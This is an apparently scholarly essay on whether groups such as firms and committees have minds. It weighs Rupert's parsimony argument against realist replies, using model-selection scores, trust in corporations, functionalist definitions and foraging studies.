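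Rupert classifies states by their kind, not by the science that studies them. He can defend this without begging the question, because his realist opponents already say that groups have beliefs in the same sense as people do. Nobody would be surprised if groups merely had some states that explained things. If a firm's preferences are of a different kind from a manager's, economists may keep them, but they aren't evidence that firms have minds. If they are of the same kind, Rupert will apply Ockham's razor to them.

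However, states of the same kind don't always compete. A body's mass and the masses of its parts are the same kind of property, and physicists don't have to choose between them. Rupert also argues that realists face a dilemma: positing freestanding group processes breaks up the unity of science, while fitting group states into the rest of psychology violates parsimony by adding unnecessary states. The second half of the dilemma assumes that the group's states exist in addition to the organised states of its members, but a realist who thinks they are identical will deny this.

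### A complete explanation, or the promise of one?

Rupert says a complete member-level explanation *seems* to be available. For a small committee with a known procedure, one often is available. For Microsoft, he names a few of the people involved but leaves out what they thought. Even Sprevak and Statham only list the kinds of thing a full account would mention. The second premise therefore partly assumes that such an account could be given.

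Rupert's argument also depends on what the explanation may include. Epstein (2022), in *Why group mental states are not exhaustively determined by member states*, argues that members' attitudes typically don't fully account for a group's attitudes. Rupert can accept this if he can count everything else as physical material or as a further attitude of some individual. He treats norms this way, since on his account individuals invent them, learn them, agree to follow them and write them down for others to read.

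Promises of this kind are easier to keep for companies than for brains. Nobody can yet trace Sally's decision to take the job through all her neurons, but investigators regularly find out who in a company decided what by reading emails and interviewing people. Rupert makes a similar point against List and Pettit, who say that we have little chance of persuading a group agent if we think about it in terms of individuals. He replies that their own procedures show whom to approach. If a group leaves each premise to a panel of experts and deduces its conclusion from the results, a lobbyist can pick the panel that looks easiest to win over, and a whole industry in the United States works this way.

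A lobbyist would have more trouble with the bank, because nobody there holds an opinion about long loans that the lobbyist could change. The right person to approach might be whoever designs the application form. But to work that out, the lobbyist would first have to notice that the bank as a whole favours short loans, and then discover that the form is one of the reasons.

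## Are explanations without group minds simpler?

Even if members' attitudes, with the rules and materials they use, can explain everything Microsoft does, that doesn't show that this explanation is simpler than one that also mentions Microsoft's intentions. Sprevak and Statham compare the two on terms that favour Rupert. Their realist about group minds keeps every belief, memo and rule in the member-level explanation and adds the company's own states. Sprevak and Statham argue that the realist's explanation is no less simple on any of the usual measures, even though it contains everything in the other explanation and more.

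### Kinds and instances

*Qualitative parsimony* concerns how many kinds of thing a theory posits. Sprevak and Statham find that theories with and without group minds tie on this measure. Cognitive scientists already posit beliefs, intentions and cognitive architectures in people, and the realist only adds more instances of these kinds, in groups. If Microsoft's states were completely unlike human ones, nobody would call the proposal a theory of group minds.

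Rupert can accept this, since his second burglar wasn't a new kind of thing either. But it is a problem for a realist who says that a firm's preferences don't compete with its managers' because the two differ in kind. The firm's preferences would then be an additional kind, and there would no longer be a tie.

*Quantitative parsimony* concerns how many things of each kind a theory posits, and philosophers disagree about whether it matters. David Lewis saw no reason to prefer the smaller number. Daniel Nolan defends the preference with a case from physics. In beta decay, atomic nuclei lost more energy than physicists could account for, and Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unknown particle, the neutrino, carried the rest away. One neutrino per decay would explain the missing energy, but so would two with half the energy each, or a million with a millionth each, and nothing physicists could measure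 at the time ruled these out. Nolan thinks it was still rational to posit one. Most people find that hypothesis better, and hypotheses chosen this way, including Pauli's, have a good record.

The record is the better of these reasons. But each neutrino is a separate particle, and Microsoft isn't separate from its employees in that way, so it is unclear how much the success of Pauli's choice bears on whether to posit a company's intention.

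### Infinitely many beliefs

Sprevak and Statham accept Nolan's principle for the sake of argument but deny that group minds increase the number of attitudes. Someone who believes that their house has six rooms also believes that it has fewer than seven, fewer than eight, and so on without end. They believe these things in the sense that they would agree if asked, even if they have never thought about them. Likewise, a chief executive who intends to develop one new operating system also intends to develop fewer than two, fewer than three, and so on. The member-level explanation is therefore already committed to an unlimited number of attitudes, and adding Microsoft's attitudes doesn't increase the total.

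This argument implies that adding a mind never makes a theory less simple. Suppose somebody claims that Sally shares her head with a second person, who has all the same beliefs and never does anything. This theory is plainly extravagant, even though the number of beliefs is unlimited with or without the second person. By the same argument, detectives could add a second burglar without making their theory less simple, because the first already has infinitely many beliefs about the number of rooms.

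The realist's list of attitudes includes everything on Rupert's list and more. It is a mistake to compare only the totals, because they can be equal even when one list includes everything on the other and more. In the mathematical sense, for example, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, but someone who believes in all the whole numbers believes in the odd ones as well as the even ones.

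Counting the bearers of minds avoids the problem. A committee of three has three bearers on Rupert's view and four on the realist's. Sprevak and Statham allow that teams and divisions might have minds too, so a firm of ten people in three teams could have 14 bearers. Realists count only groups with the right organisation, so they aren't committed to the 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 extra minds there would be if every set of two or more of the ten were an agent. By this measure realism adds one mind for every group agent, which makes it modestly less parsimonious.

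### One organisation, described twice

Sprevak and Statham have a stronger argument when they identify Microsoft's cognitive architecture with the organisation that Rupert already describes. But they say this only about the architecture, and rely on an argument from infinity for the mental states. A realist would do better to treat both in the same way and say that Microsoft's intention, on a given day, is a certain arrangement of employees' attitudes, plans and files. Counting the intention as something further would then be double counting, like counting two gloves and a pair as three things.

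If the intention is that arrangement, it can't have any effect on that occasion that the arrangement doesn't have. So the realist can't meet Rupert's demand by finding something that Microsoft caused and its organised employees didn't. But the realist can still say, with List and Menzies, that the company would have acted the same way if a different arrangement had realised the same intention.

The realist must also accept group minds wherever the same organisation exists, even in a smuggling ring or among clerks who have no idea that they belong to a group. Identifying a group's mind with its organisation avoids positing an extra entity, but it provides no evidence that the group has a mind. A heap of sand is nothing beyond its grains, but that is no reason to think it has memories. The realist still needs an argument that Microsoft's organisation is cognitive.

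### Shorter explanations

Philosophers also call a theory simple if it is *elegant*, meaning that it has few undefined terms or takes few words to state. Sprevak and Statham argue that the realist needs no more undefined terms, or *primitive predicates*, than Rupert does. A theory of group minds has to explain what it means for a group to have an intention, so "Microsoft intends" will be a defined term.

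A realist who defined a group's "intends" in terms of what employees think and do would show how to restate facts about the group as facts about its members, and non-redundant realists say that one can't readily do this. A functionalist can do better by applying "intends" to any state that plays a certain role in a system. The same word then covers Sally and Microsoft, and neither needs a new primitive. So the tie in simplicity holds, provided that functionalism is true and the group's state really plays that role.

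Sprevak and Statham think the realist's explanations may be shorter. Suppose an employee looks up a figure on a hard drive. A member-level explanation has to cover how the drive stores the figure, how the employee reads and understands it, why the employee trusts it, and how it then affects what the company does. The realist can say that the company retrieved the figure from long-term memory. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar point about Otto, who keeps a museum's address in his notebook. They thought it "pointlessly complex" to explain his walk there through his beliefs about the notebook rather than to treat the notebook as part of his memory.

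But Sprevak and Statham's realist is supposed to keep the member-level explanation, and adding a sentence about the company's memory makes that explanation longer. It gets shorter only if the sentence replaces the details about the hard drive, and then it no longer contains everything Rupert's does. Rupert can also use the short sentence as shorthand, just as he can talk about the average family. Brevity may explain why people talk about what companies remember, but it gives no reason to take such talk literally.

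Sprevak and Statham conclude only that simplicity can't by itself show group-level explanations to be worse. They don't say that group minds exist, or that no other argument could count against them. Even without the argument from infinity, they have shown that most of the measures don't favour Rupert. The exception is the number of minds, which matters only if positing fewer minds makes a theory more likely to be true.

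### Silence and denial

In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, the philosopher of science Elliott Sober examines the rule that one should credit an animal with a mental life no more sophisticated than is needed to explain its behaviour. He finds that citing "Ockham's razor" is not enough to justify the rule, because people use that name for different principles. Steel (2016), reviewing Sober's book *Ockham's Razors*, describes two of them. According to the *razor of silence*, one shouldn't assert that an unnecessary cause exists. According to the *razor of denial*, one should infer that it doesn't.

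The encyclopedia OECS illustrates the difference with a remark by John Stuart Mill, who saw no point in explaining an event by both *A* and *B* when *A* is enough. Someone who follows Mill asserts *A* and leaves *B* open. This is easy to justify, since "*A* and *B*" can never be more probable than *A* alone. Denying *B* is riskier, because "*A* and not *B*" might be much less probable than "*A* and *B*".

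Rupert's argument needs the razor of denial, since it ends with the tentative conclusion that groups have no cognitive states. One way to justify a denial is to show that the evidence is more probable if the simpler theory is true. Let *M* be a complete member-level explanation, *G* the claim that Microsoft has an intention of its own, and *E* what the company does. If *M* really is complete, adding or denying *G* makes no difference to how strongly we should expect *E*:

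P(*E* | *M* and *G*) = P(*E* | *M* and not *G*).

The company's behaviour then can't favour either side. Rupert's claim that members explain everything a group does supports taking no position on whether groups have minds. But the more complete that explanation is, the less evidence the behaviour gives us about whether to deny that they do.

Rupert could instead say that group minds were improbable to begin with. Sober compares such claims to the assumption that a basket is more likely to contain exactly one apple than exactly two. That may be true, but we would want evidence from actual baskets or a well-supported theory of how people fill them. Unlike detectives, who can look up how often burglars work in pairs, we have no records of how often organisations have minds, so a low starting probability would have to come from a theory of what minds are.

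### Do only fundamental things count?

The metaphysician Jonathan Schaffer has proposed that only *fundamental* posits count against a theory. Suppose one physicist posits a hundred kinds of particle and another shows that they all consist of ten kinds of string. The second theory posits 110 kinds of thing, but it looks like an improvement. Schaffer calls the revised principle the Laser. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra explain in *The Razor and the Laser* that it distinguishes what a theory is committed to from what counts against it, and treats anything derivative as "a commitment without a cost". Since both camps agree that groups depend on their members, group attitudes would not count against a theory that includes them.

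Baron and Tallant (2018), in *Do not revise Ockham's razor without necessity*, reply that the second physicist's theory is better because it unifies more, and that scientists do count derivative things. In the 1950s, Léon Croizat explained why regions separated by natural barriers have different species partly by the movement of land masses. His critics preferred the older theory that species had spread and then evolved separately, and objected to his extra mechanism and the new kind of entity it required. Tectonic plates are nobody's idea of a fundamental entity, yet the critics counted them as a cost. (Later evidence favoured the plates.)

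The example does show that scientists avoid positing unnecessary things even when those things aren't fundamental. But Croizat and his critics also disagreed about what had happened to the rocks. Rupert and a realist could agree about every employee, rule and file at Microsoft and still disagree about its intentions, so the example doesn't show whether positing those intentions makes a theory less simple. The Laser gives no reason to believe in them either, since it doesn't count any derivative mind against a theory's simplicity, even one belonging to the shoppers in a supermarket.

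### Three models of one firm

Parsimony has a clearer justification when the aim is prediction. A model with many adjustable numbers, or *parameters*, can fit old data closely by fitting accidents that won't recur. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike proved, from fairly general assumptions, that one can estimate how well a model will predict new data from its fit and its number of parameters. The usual form of his score is

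AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of parameters and *L* is the highest probability that the model can give to the data when one sets them as well as possible. Lower scores are better. Sober uses ln *L* − *k*, for which higher is better, but the two scores rank models in the same order.

Sober applies this to experiments by Brian Hare and colleagues, in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant one. The low-ranking chimpanzee tended to take food behind an opaque barrier, where its rival couldn't see it, but a transparent barrier had no such effect. It also tended to take food that the experimenters had hidden while the rival was away. One can explain each result by a separate belief about barriers or about who was present, or explain them all by one belief about what the rival had seen. Sober's model with separate beliefs has six parameters, while his model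 with one belief has two. So crediting the chimpanzee with a more sophisticated belief can make the model simpler.

The same can happen with groups. In an invented example, a researcher wants to predict when a firm will apply for patents, hire engineers and refuse offers for its inventions. A member-level model gives each of four managers' opinions a separate weight for each action, which makes 12 parameters. A group-level model uses only the firm's recorded judgment about whether an invention is worth developing, with one weight per action. A third model keeps all 12 weights and adds one for the firm's judgment.

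| Model | *k* | ln *L* | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' opinions | 12 | −100 | 224 |
| Firm's judgment | 3 | −104 | **214** |
| Managers' opinions and firm's judgment | 13 | −100 | 226 |

The model based on the managers' opinions fits the old data better than the group-level model, which uses the firm's judgment, and makes the data about 55 times as probable (*e*⁴). But it has nine more parameters, so the group-level model has the best score. The model that combines the two has the worst score, because adding the firm's judgment to the managers' opinions doesn't improve the fit at all. The firm's judgment would have to raise ln *L* by more than 1 to be worth including.

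Rupert and the realist can therefore both claim parsimony without contradicting each other. Rupert is thinking of someone who accepts the whole member-level explanation and then adds a group state, as in the third model. A realist who looks for patterns that the details obscure is thinking of the second model, where the group state replaces the details.

### What a good score leaves open

A critic can also replace the details about each manager with something simpler that doesn't mention a group's judgment. AIC's penalty depends on how many parameters a model has, not on how many causes it describes. Sober gives the example of a model in which any number of genes affect an organism's chance of survival, but only through how many favourable variants it has, so two parameters are enough. Similarly, the researcher could predict each of the firm's actions from how many managers think the invention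 worth developing. This model needs only one weight per action, and if it fits as well as the model that uses the firm's judgment, it will also score 214. The group-level model's better score therefore shows that it isn't worth tracking each manager separately, but doesn't show that the firm has a mind.

Which model wins also depends on the amount of data. If the researcher collected three times as many records and each model's average fit stayed the same, ln *L* would be −300 for the managers' opinions and −312 for the firm's judgment. The scores would then be 624 and 630, and the member-level model would win. But whether the firm has attitudes can't depend on how many records the researcher collects.

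Sober explains why such scores don't settle what exists. Akaike's method estimates predictive accuracy, and we can sometimes expect a model we know is false to predict better than a true one. A fictionalist such as Moen could therefore use the group-level model every day. But the things a useful model mentions may still be real. Doctors may use a simplified model of how smoking and asbestos cause cancer without doubting that people smoke. The claim "Beliefs exist" has no adjustable parameters, so it isn't a model in the relevant sense and has no score.

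### Parsimony on the realists' side

List and Pettit claim in *Group Agency* that treating a group as one agent often makes for "greater descriptive and explanatory parsimony". Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, objects that this is only a practical advantage. Describing a group as one agent saves words and effort, which Spiegel calls epistemic parsimony. But Spiegel thinks a theory of individuals who coordinate their intentions has more ontological parsimony, meaning that it assumes less about what exists. Spiegel takes this theory from the anthropologist Michael Tomasello, who argues that early humans had to hunt together or starve, and so developed an ability to pursue shared goals. On Spiegel's reading, when Tomasello calls the hunters a "we", the word is a convenient abbreviation for the individual hunters, not a name for an additional agent.

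Spiegel also complains that List and Pettit compare groups to a brain and its neurons but give no example of a group that one can describe better without mentioning its members. The patent committee with changing rules comes close, since "the committee accepts the conclusion" stays the same while the member-level description needs another clause for each new rule. Still, the distinction between using fewer words and positing fewer entities is a good one, and the AIC example supports it.

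Spiegel's own analogy is less helpful to the critics. The laws of thermodynamics are simpler to use than a description of every particle, although physicists can derive them from statistical mechanics. Spiegel uses this to illustrate that a convenient description needn't introduce a new level of existence. But physicists who explain temperature by the motion of particles don't conclude that nothing has a temperature. If group attitudes were like temperature, they would exist, as the realist claims, even though they would be nothing beyond what individuals do, as Spiegel claims.

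### Can one skip the question of cost?

Popescu (2021), in *The Easy Approach to Group Agency*, argues that weighing rival theories by what they posit is the wrong way to decide whether group agents exist. Popescu follows the philosopher Amie Thomasson, for whom things of a given kind exist if and only if the conditions for applying the word for them are met. For example, a corporation exists once somebody has filed the right papers and paid the fees. Popescu's argument for group agents is equally brief:

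1. Parliament takes decisions for us.
2. Taking a decision is an action, and whatever acts is an agent.
3. Parliament is a group.
4. So there is at least one group agent.

Parsimony is irrelevant here, because anyone who accepts that Parliament makes decisions has already accepted a group agent, and there is no further question of whether it really exists.

The weak point in Popescu's argument is the first step. Everyone agrees that the sentence about Parliament is acceptable, but Rupert will say that facts about members of parliament make it true, and Moen may call it a useful fiction. One could argue just as easily that there is a group with 3.14 members, since the average American family has 3.14 members and whatever has members is a group. Anyone who rejects this argument but accepts Popescu's has to show that the sentence about Parliament is literal, which is the point in dispute.

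Popescu might answer that philosophers who ask for more than the ordinary rules of language provide are asking a question with no clear meaning. That may be a fair reply to someone who asks whether Parliament exists "in reality", but Rupert is asking whether a term from cognitive science applies to groups, and he expects evidence to settle it. Thomasson herself is more cautious than Popescu and doesn't think the existence of groups trivially implies that they have agency. On her account, we should look for the conditions under which "believes" applies to something, and filing papers with a registrar probably isn't enough to meet them.

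## Are group attitudes the same kind of state as human beliefs?

A company's debt can explain why it sells a factory, but the debt is not a mental state. So even if a realist finds a state of a group that explains something no description of the members can, they still need a further argument to show that the state is a belief.

Economists and newspaper readers talk about what firms believe, but the same word can cover different things. In *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, Rupert gives the example of "jade", a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that look alike but differ chemically. Gold, by contrast, is a *natural kind*, a category that matches a real division in nature, and what chemists learn from one sample holds for others. Rupert takes realists to think that a firm's beliefs and a person's beliefs are like two samples of gold, but he suspects that they are more like jadeite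 and nephrite.

### Taking economists at their word

The more detailed form of List's argument that social scientists need group agents relies on the idea of *ontological commitment*. On a definition from the philosopher W. V. Quine, a theory is committed to whatever has to exist for the theory to be true. The argument's first premise is that our best theories of some social phenomena, such as the behaviour of firms in markets, ascribe beliefs and desires to groups, which commits those theories to group agents. The second premise is that we should provisionally accept what our best theories are committed to.

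The first premise is an empirical claim about social science, and List gives the economic theory of the firm as an example. A textbook firm can sell any amount at a price of 10 and pays *q*² to produce *q* units. Its profit is 10*q* − *q*², which is highest when *q* = 5. If the price rises to 12, the best output rises to 6. An economist who assumes that the firm maximises profit can predict this increase without knowing anything about its staff.

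This model contains something like a desire, but hardly a belief, because the firm responds to the actual price. Models in which firms are uncertain about demand, or about what their rivals will do, fit List's view better, since they attribute probability estimates as well as aims to the firm. But a prediction from either kind of model could come true for other reasons. Perhaps managers copy whichever competitor is doing well, and firms that produce the wrong amount go bankrupt. The surviving firms would then behave as if they were maximising profit, whether or not any of them wanted to.

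Many economists are content to say that even people only behave as if they had beliefs and preferences. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish two views of the beliefs and preferences in economic models. *Mentalists* take them to be real, like electrons, while *behaviourists* take them to be a convenient way of describing what people choose. Psychologists largely gave up behaviourism after Noam Chomsky attacked it in 1959, but it is still influential in economics. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who defend a "mindless economics", hold that two theories with the same implications for choices are the same theory. If they are right, economists can accept the theory of the firm without accepting that firms have beliefs.

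Dietrich and List reply that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Economists can likewise use choices as evidence for theories about minds, along with other evidence, such as what people say.

This is a good defence of attributing beliefs to consumers, but it doesn't easily apply to firms. The other evidence about a firm consists largely of minutes, emails and interviews, which are also evidence of what its employees think. So an economist could be a mentalist about people and a behaviourist about firms.

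Some economists don't treat firms as agents. Veldman and Willmott (2022), in *Social ontology of the modern corporation*, describe the influential approach of Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who treat the corporation as a legal fiction and its organisation as a "nexus of contracts". The agents in their theory are the managers, who act on behalf of shareholders. List can answer that economists use different models for different questions, and that the first premise concerns only some of these models, but this makes the second premise harder to apply. If one successful theory describes the firm as an agent and another describes it as a bundle of contracts, we can't take both at face value.

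Scientists do not take every part of a successful theory literally. Physicists use frictionless surfaces in their calculations without believing that they exist. List's argument therefore needs a reason to think that the firm's beliefs are more like electrons than like frictionless surfaces.

### Trusting a bank

In *From Trust to Corporate Agency*, Tallant and Pouryousefi start from what people do as well as what economists write. Philosophical theories of trust generally require the trusted party to be a moral agent, and people speak, behave and theorise as if they trust corporations. Tallant and Pouryousefi argue that people thereby treat corporations as moral agents, and that this practice can justify the view that corporations are moral agents.

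Trust seems to require an agent because it differs from reliance. *On the possibility of a normative account of corporate trust* (Pouryousefi and Tallant, 2025) uses the example of someone who "trusts" a shelf to hold a vase, but only in the sense of relying on it. If the shelf collapses, they have no reason to feel betrayed. Trusting a friend to keep a promise also involves believing that the friend has made a commitment, on one theory, or expecting goodwill, on another. On either theory, resentment is fitting if the friend breaks the promise.

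People do resent companies. When Volkswagen turned out to have misled the public about its cars' emissions, its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned, but it is natural to be angry with the company as well as with him. Pouryousefi and Tallant also cite survey findings that people's trust in banks differs considerably from their trust in bankers.

The survey findings show that trust in a bank isn't just trust in the average banker, but they don't show that it is trust in an agent. Someone may think bankers are greedy and still leave their savings with a bank, because its rules, its auditors and the law limit what greedy people can do. That person is relying on these safeguards, much as one relies on a well-built shelf. Pouryousefi and Tallant consider the reply that people who say they trust firms are confusing trust with reliance. They think this reply is too quick and would require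 major changes to ordinary practice, but they don't claim to have refuted it.

The trust argument is also meant to establish more than List's. A moral agent must be able to recognise that it has done wrong and, plausibly, to regret it. Pouryousefi and Tallant suggest that a firm might have a functional equivalent of regret. They also recommend starting from the view of Stephanie Collins, who agrees with Hess that an organisation is a material object and thinks that it inherits its members' experiences. But if Volkswagen's regret is simply the regret of people at Volkswagen, a critic can accept it without accepting that there is any mind beyond theirs.

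Rupert thinks everyday talk about minds can decide, at most, what to call the categories that cognitive scientists discover. He responds similarly to a moral argument from List and Pettit. They think the blame due to a group's members sometimes adds up to less than the harm deserves, so there must be a group agent to bear the rest. Rupert replies that intuitions about blame are among the things cognitive scientists have to explain, and can't establish what exists. This seems right about beliefs, since people may badly want somebody to blame after an accident even when nobody is to blame.

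### One role or a whole network

Rupert finds List and Pettit's three-part definition of an agent too schematic. The definition works because readers already know how to explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires. It doesn't show that these everyday categories are natural kinds, or that firms share whatever states cognitive scientists find in people.

He presses the point using the realists' own functionalism, on which the causes and effects that define a mental state include other mental states. One can write such a definition as a *Ramsey sentence*, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, by stating a whole theory and replacing its psychological terms with variables. Suppose a very small theory holds that falling orders cause the belief that demand is weak, and that this belief, together with a desire to avoid waste, causes a cut in production. Its Ramsey sentence is

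∃*x* ∃*y* (falling orders cause *x*, and *x* together with *y* causes a cut in production).

In words, there are two states related to orders and production in this way. The belief that demand is weak is whatever state plays the role of *x*. Both a baker who works alone and a firm with a thousand employees can have such a state.

But a theory of the baker's mind contains much more. Her belief may make her anxious, slip her mind during a football match, appear in a dream, and affect how she hears a customer's remark. Each of these adds a clause to the sentence, and the firm satisfies hardly any of them. A theory of firms would have clauses about departments and shareholders that the baker doesn't satisfy. Since the sentence defines all its states together, Rupert concludes that humans and groups share none of the relevant states.

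He thinks realists overlook this because they compare fragments. A game-theoretic model describes two players facing one choice and omits everything else about them, so a corporation setting prices looks just like a person managing a household budget. Cognitive scientists also work with fragments, but they hope to combine these into a single system in which understanding speech, recognising faces and planning all affect one another. If we compare whole systems, the overlap is likely to be small.

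Taken strictly, however, the argument rules out too many believers. Someone who never dreams, or who can't recognise faces, would also fail to satisfy the full sentence, and chimpanzees would have no beliefs. A functionalist therefore has to count states as beliefs if they match the human role closely enough. Rupert can still say that a firm's states don't come close, but he then has to say how close a match is required.

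List observes that corporations often fit the economist's model of a rational, self-interested agent better than most people do. This supports his first premise, that economists can successfully treat firms as agents, but it also raises another difficulty for the realist. If human beliefs and desires don't work as the model describes, a firm that fits it perfectly has states that work differently from ours. Rupert similarly complains that List and Pettit explain in detail how to make a group's judgments consistent and complete but do little to show that human minds have these properties.

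### The tweak-and-extend test

Other realists look for similar mechanisms in groups and brains. Robert Goldstone and Georg Theiner, for example, suggest that both might use lateral inhibition, in which active units suppress their neighbours. Rupert thinks this strategy fails when the details are compared. According to one theory, when a person reaches for something, a circuit in the motor system receives a copy of the command, predicts where the hand will land and corrects the movement on the way. Cognitive scientists have described many such details, and it would be very surprising if a court worked in the same way.

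Rupert admits that it would be chauvinistic to demand that groups think as humans do. A group might think differently, just as a whale is a mammal without being much like a mouse. To decide when two different things belong to one broader kind, he proposes the *tweak-and-extend* test. Scientists start with a model that works for a standard case, then add terms or adjust values to model other cases. If the best models of two phenomena belong to one family built this way, that is evidence that the phenomena belong to one kind.

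His example is the harmonic oscillator. For small swings, the simplest equation for a pendulum is *x*″ = −*ax*, where *x* is its distance from the resting position, *x*″ is its acceleration, and *a* is larger for shorter pendulums. Friction adds a term that depends on the velocity, *x*′, and a regular push adds another:

*x*″ = −*ax* − *bx*′ + *F* cos *ωt*.

The same equation, with different values, describes a car bouncing on its springs. By contrast, Rupert says, nobody could tweak a neural network model into a look-up table without excessive contortions.

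Enough small changes might turn any model into any other. Rupert's simplest answer is to let experts judge when a model has changed too much to count as the same model. His better answer is to check whether the part that two models share explains anything. The models of the pendulum and the car share the term −*ax*. A pendulum cut to a quarter of its length swings twice as fast, and a car with springs four times as stiff bounces about twice as fast. The shared term explains both changes, so the similarity between the models isn't just notational.

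A realist could try the test on belief. Suppose a shopkeeper will gain 300 from extra umbrellas if the weekend is wet, and the umbrellas cost 100 whatever the weather. If *p* is the shopkeeper's probability of rain, it pays to order them when 300*p* > 100, or *p* is more than a third. The realist can model a supermarket chain in the same way, with different amounts and a delay for meetings. If a worsening forecast makes both of them order at the points the model predicts, *p* helps explain what each does. But a simple ordering program with no staff would pass too, so the test would show only that the shopkeeper and the chain share something that requires very little of either.

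### How groups fare

Rupert applies the test to cognition as a whole. He decides which mechanisms belong to a person's cognitive architecture by asking how likely some are to contribute to behaviour given that others do. When someone walks around a chair, for example, a mechanism that works out shapes from shading rarely contributes without one that detects edges. The architecture consists of the mechanisms that appear most often in combinations with high conditional probabilities, across many types of behaviour. This tends to exclude tools such as hammers, which contribute to driving in nails but not to conversation.

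Rupert then imagines that social scientists find a lasting set of mechanisms in a group, but that a new measure describes it best, namely how much the involvement of one mechanism changes the chance that two others are involved. Because this measure is only a slight modification of the old one, the group would still have cognition, though of a different species from ours.

This is the best case he can make for the realist, and he doubts that it is good enough. Almost any lasting system has parts that work together more closely than they work with anything outside, and one could apply similar measures to chemical systems. The kind that the models share is therefore too *thin*, because so many things belong to it that membership explains little. A *thicker* kind might also require a cognitive system to use representations, for instance, or to have real memories. But each added condition makes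 ordinary groups less likely to qualify.

He also thinks that groups aren't flexible enough. The US Supreme Court issues decisions and a basketball team plays basketball, but neither does much else as a group. People are more flexible than any single mechanism in their heads, whereas groups are nearly always less flexible than their members. This argument is more convincing for courts than for large firms. A multinational may write software, fight lawsuits, lobby governments and run a pension scheme, and no employee could do all of that. But its employees can do things it can't, such as tell jokes and comfort children, so it is hard to say which is more flexible without a way to measure flexibility.

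Finally, the test compares only our *best* models, and Rupert expects parsimony to keep group representations out of the best models of groups. The argument about kinds therefore depends partly on parsimony. Someone who thinks that realism adds little or no complexity will not be persuaded by this last reason, but can still accept the other two.

Rupert tentatively concludes that the models have too little in common to establish even a generic kind. But he allows that flexible behavior may require many mechanisms to work together in overlapping combinations, as they do in people. If so, that structure would be more central to cognition than he supposes, and it would be worth looking for in groups.

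### What a realist can say

The easiest option is to define belief thinly, by its function, as any state that represents how things are and guides action in light of the system's aims. List's argument supports no more than this, but the definition still allows some predictions. If a firm has such a state about its market, we can expect it to act differently when its aims change. But on this view the ordering program has beliefs too, and little else that psychologists know about belief applies to the firm. We couldn't infer, for example, that the firm will forget what it believes or cling to it out of pride. Realism also becomes much less striking, since a critic who denies that Microsoft has a mind like Sally's might accept that it has states of this sort.

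An interpretivist, such as Tollefsen, can deny that natural kinds matter. If having a belief is just behaving in a way that others can make sense of by ascribing it, it doesn't matter how much the networks inside a firm and a person have in common. This fits the trust argument, which also relies on how people treat firms. But on this view, puppets may count as believers. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body with no brain, which a computer on Mars controls by radio so that it behaves like an ordinary person. A more familiar case is a shell company that does whatever its lawyers dictate. Corver's version of interpretivism can exclude the shell company because it allows the interpreter to look inside. But an interpreter who looks inside finds the intentions of individuals, and Rupert will ask why those aren't enough.

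The remaining option is that human belief and group belief are two species of a broader kind. This preserves the claim that made realism interesting, that firms and people literally have something mental in common, and allows for all the differences between them. It is also the hardest option to defend. The realist would have to adapt a model of how human beliefs form and change to firms, and show that the part the two models share explains something in both. That part would have to include more than a probability and a threshold, or the ordering program would belong to the kind too. The adapted model would also have to be better than one that describes only the employees and their rules.

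## What evidence from real groups would settle the matter?

Once we have a complete description of a group's members, with their rules and materials, no state of the group itself can improve our predictions of what the group does, whether or not that state is a genuine belief. A realist therefore can't expect to find a group whose own state provides such an improvement. A person's beliefs wouldn't add anything to a complete description of her brain and surroundings either, so a critic who demands this extra prediction from a group's beliefs is asking for something that no person's beliefs provide.

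A group state can't add anything to complete data about a group's members, but researchers studying real groups never have complete data. They may have only each member's score on one test, and then almost any measurement of the group as a whole will improve their predictions by picking up something they left out. Suppose a researcher asks the members of the patent committee only whether an invention is new. Reading the committee's minutes would help the researcher predict whether the committee will file for a patent, but so would asking the members whether the invention would sell. Adding a group state to incomplete data therefore improves predictions too easily for the improvement to settle the matter.

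### Three tests

It is more useful to ask the reverse question, whether details about the members still matter once we know the group's state. This is the first of three feasible tests. If the committee has accepted the conclusion, it will file, whichever of the sixteen profiles led to the decision.

| Test | What a realist hopes to find | What would count against the realist |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Once we know the group's state, more detail about members doesn't change our predictions | Groups in the same state act differently, depending on who thinks what |
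| Replacement | The state lasts, and goes on predicting, as members leave and others join | The group's behaviour changes to suit the newcomers |
| Rivals | The state predicts new cases better than equally complex descriptions of members | An equally complex description of members does as well or better |

The screening test uses the idea of difference-making, and the comparison with rivals uses the penalty that model selection applies to extra parameters. Both depend on choosing in advance which behaviour to predict. For example, we may be able to predict from a firm's decision to leave a country that somebody will end the lease on its shop, but not how polite that person will be about it.

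Replacing a group's members is informative only if the new members differ from the old ones. If a firm hires people who already agree with it, their own opinions will explain why it carries on as before. Researchers should therefore look for newcomers who disagree with the group's position or have never heard of it.

A state could pass all three tests without being a belief, as the temperature of the water in the flask might.

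### Animals at two food sites

Rupert looks for intelligent group behaviour in foraging research that he takes from Goldstone and Gureckis. If 80% of the food is at one site and 20% at another, roughly 80% of the animals nearby tend to go to the first site. One might say that the population as a whole has solved the problem of eating the food efficiently, and that its distribution in space is the state that explains how.

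Rupert replies that the behavior of individual animals explains the distribution. A great tit visits each site in proportion to the food it has found there, so a hundred great tits will split about 80 to 20 "by simple aggregation". If the birds choose independently, the number at the richer site will have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4, so it will be between 72 and 88 about 95% of the time.

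An *ideal free distribution*, in which each animal goes where it will get the most to eat, would produce the same split. Once 80 animals are at the richer site and 20 at the other, the food per animal is equal and none gains by moving. Some cichlid fish seem to fit this account better than Rupert's. When Godin and Keenleyside put larvae into both ends of a tank, the fish divided in roughly the right proportions before most of them had caught anything at both ends, so they can't have been matching their visits to what they had found.

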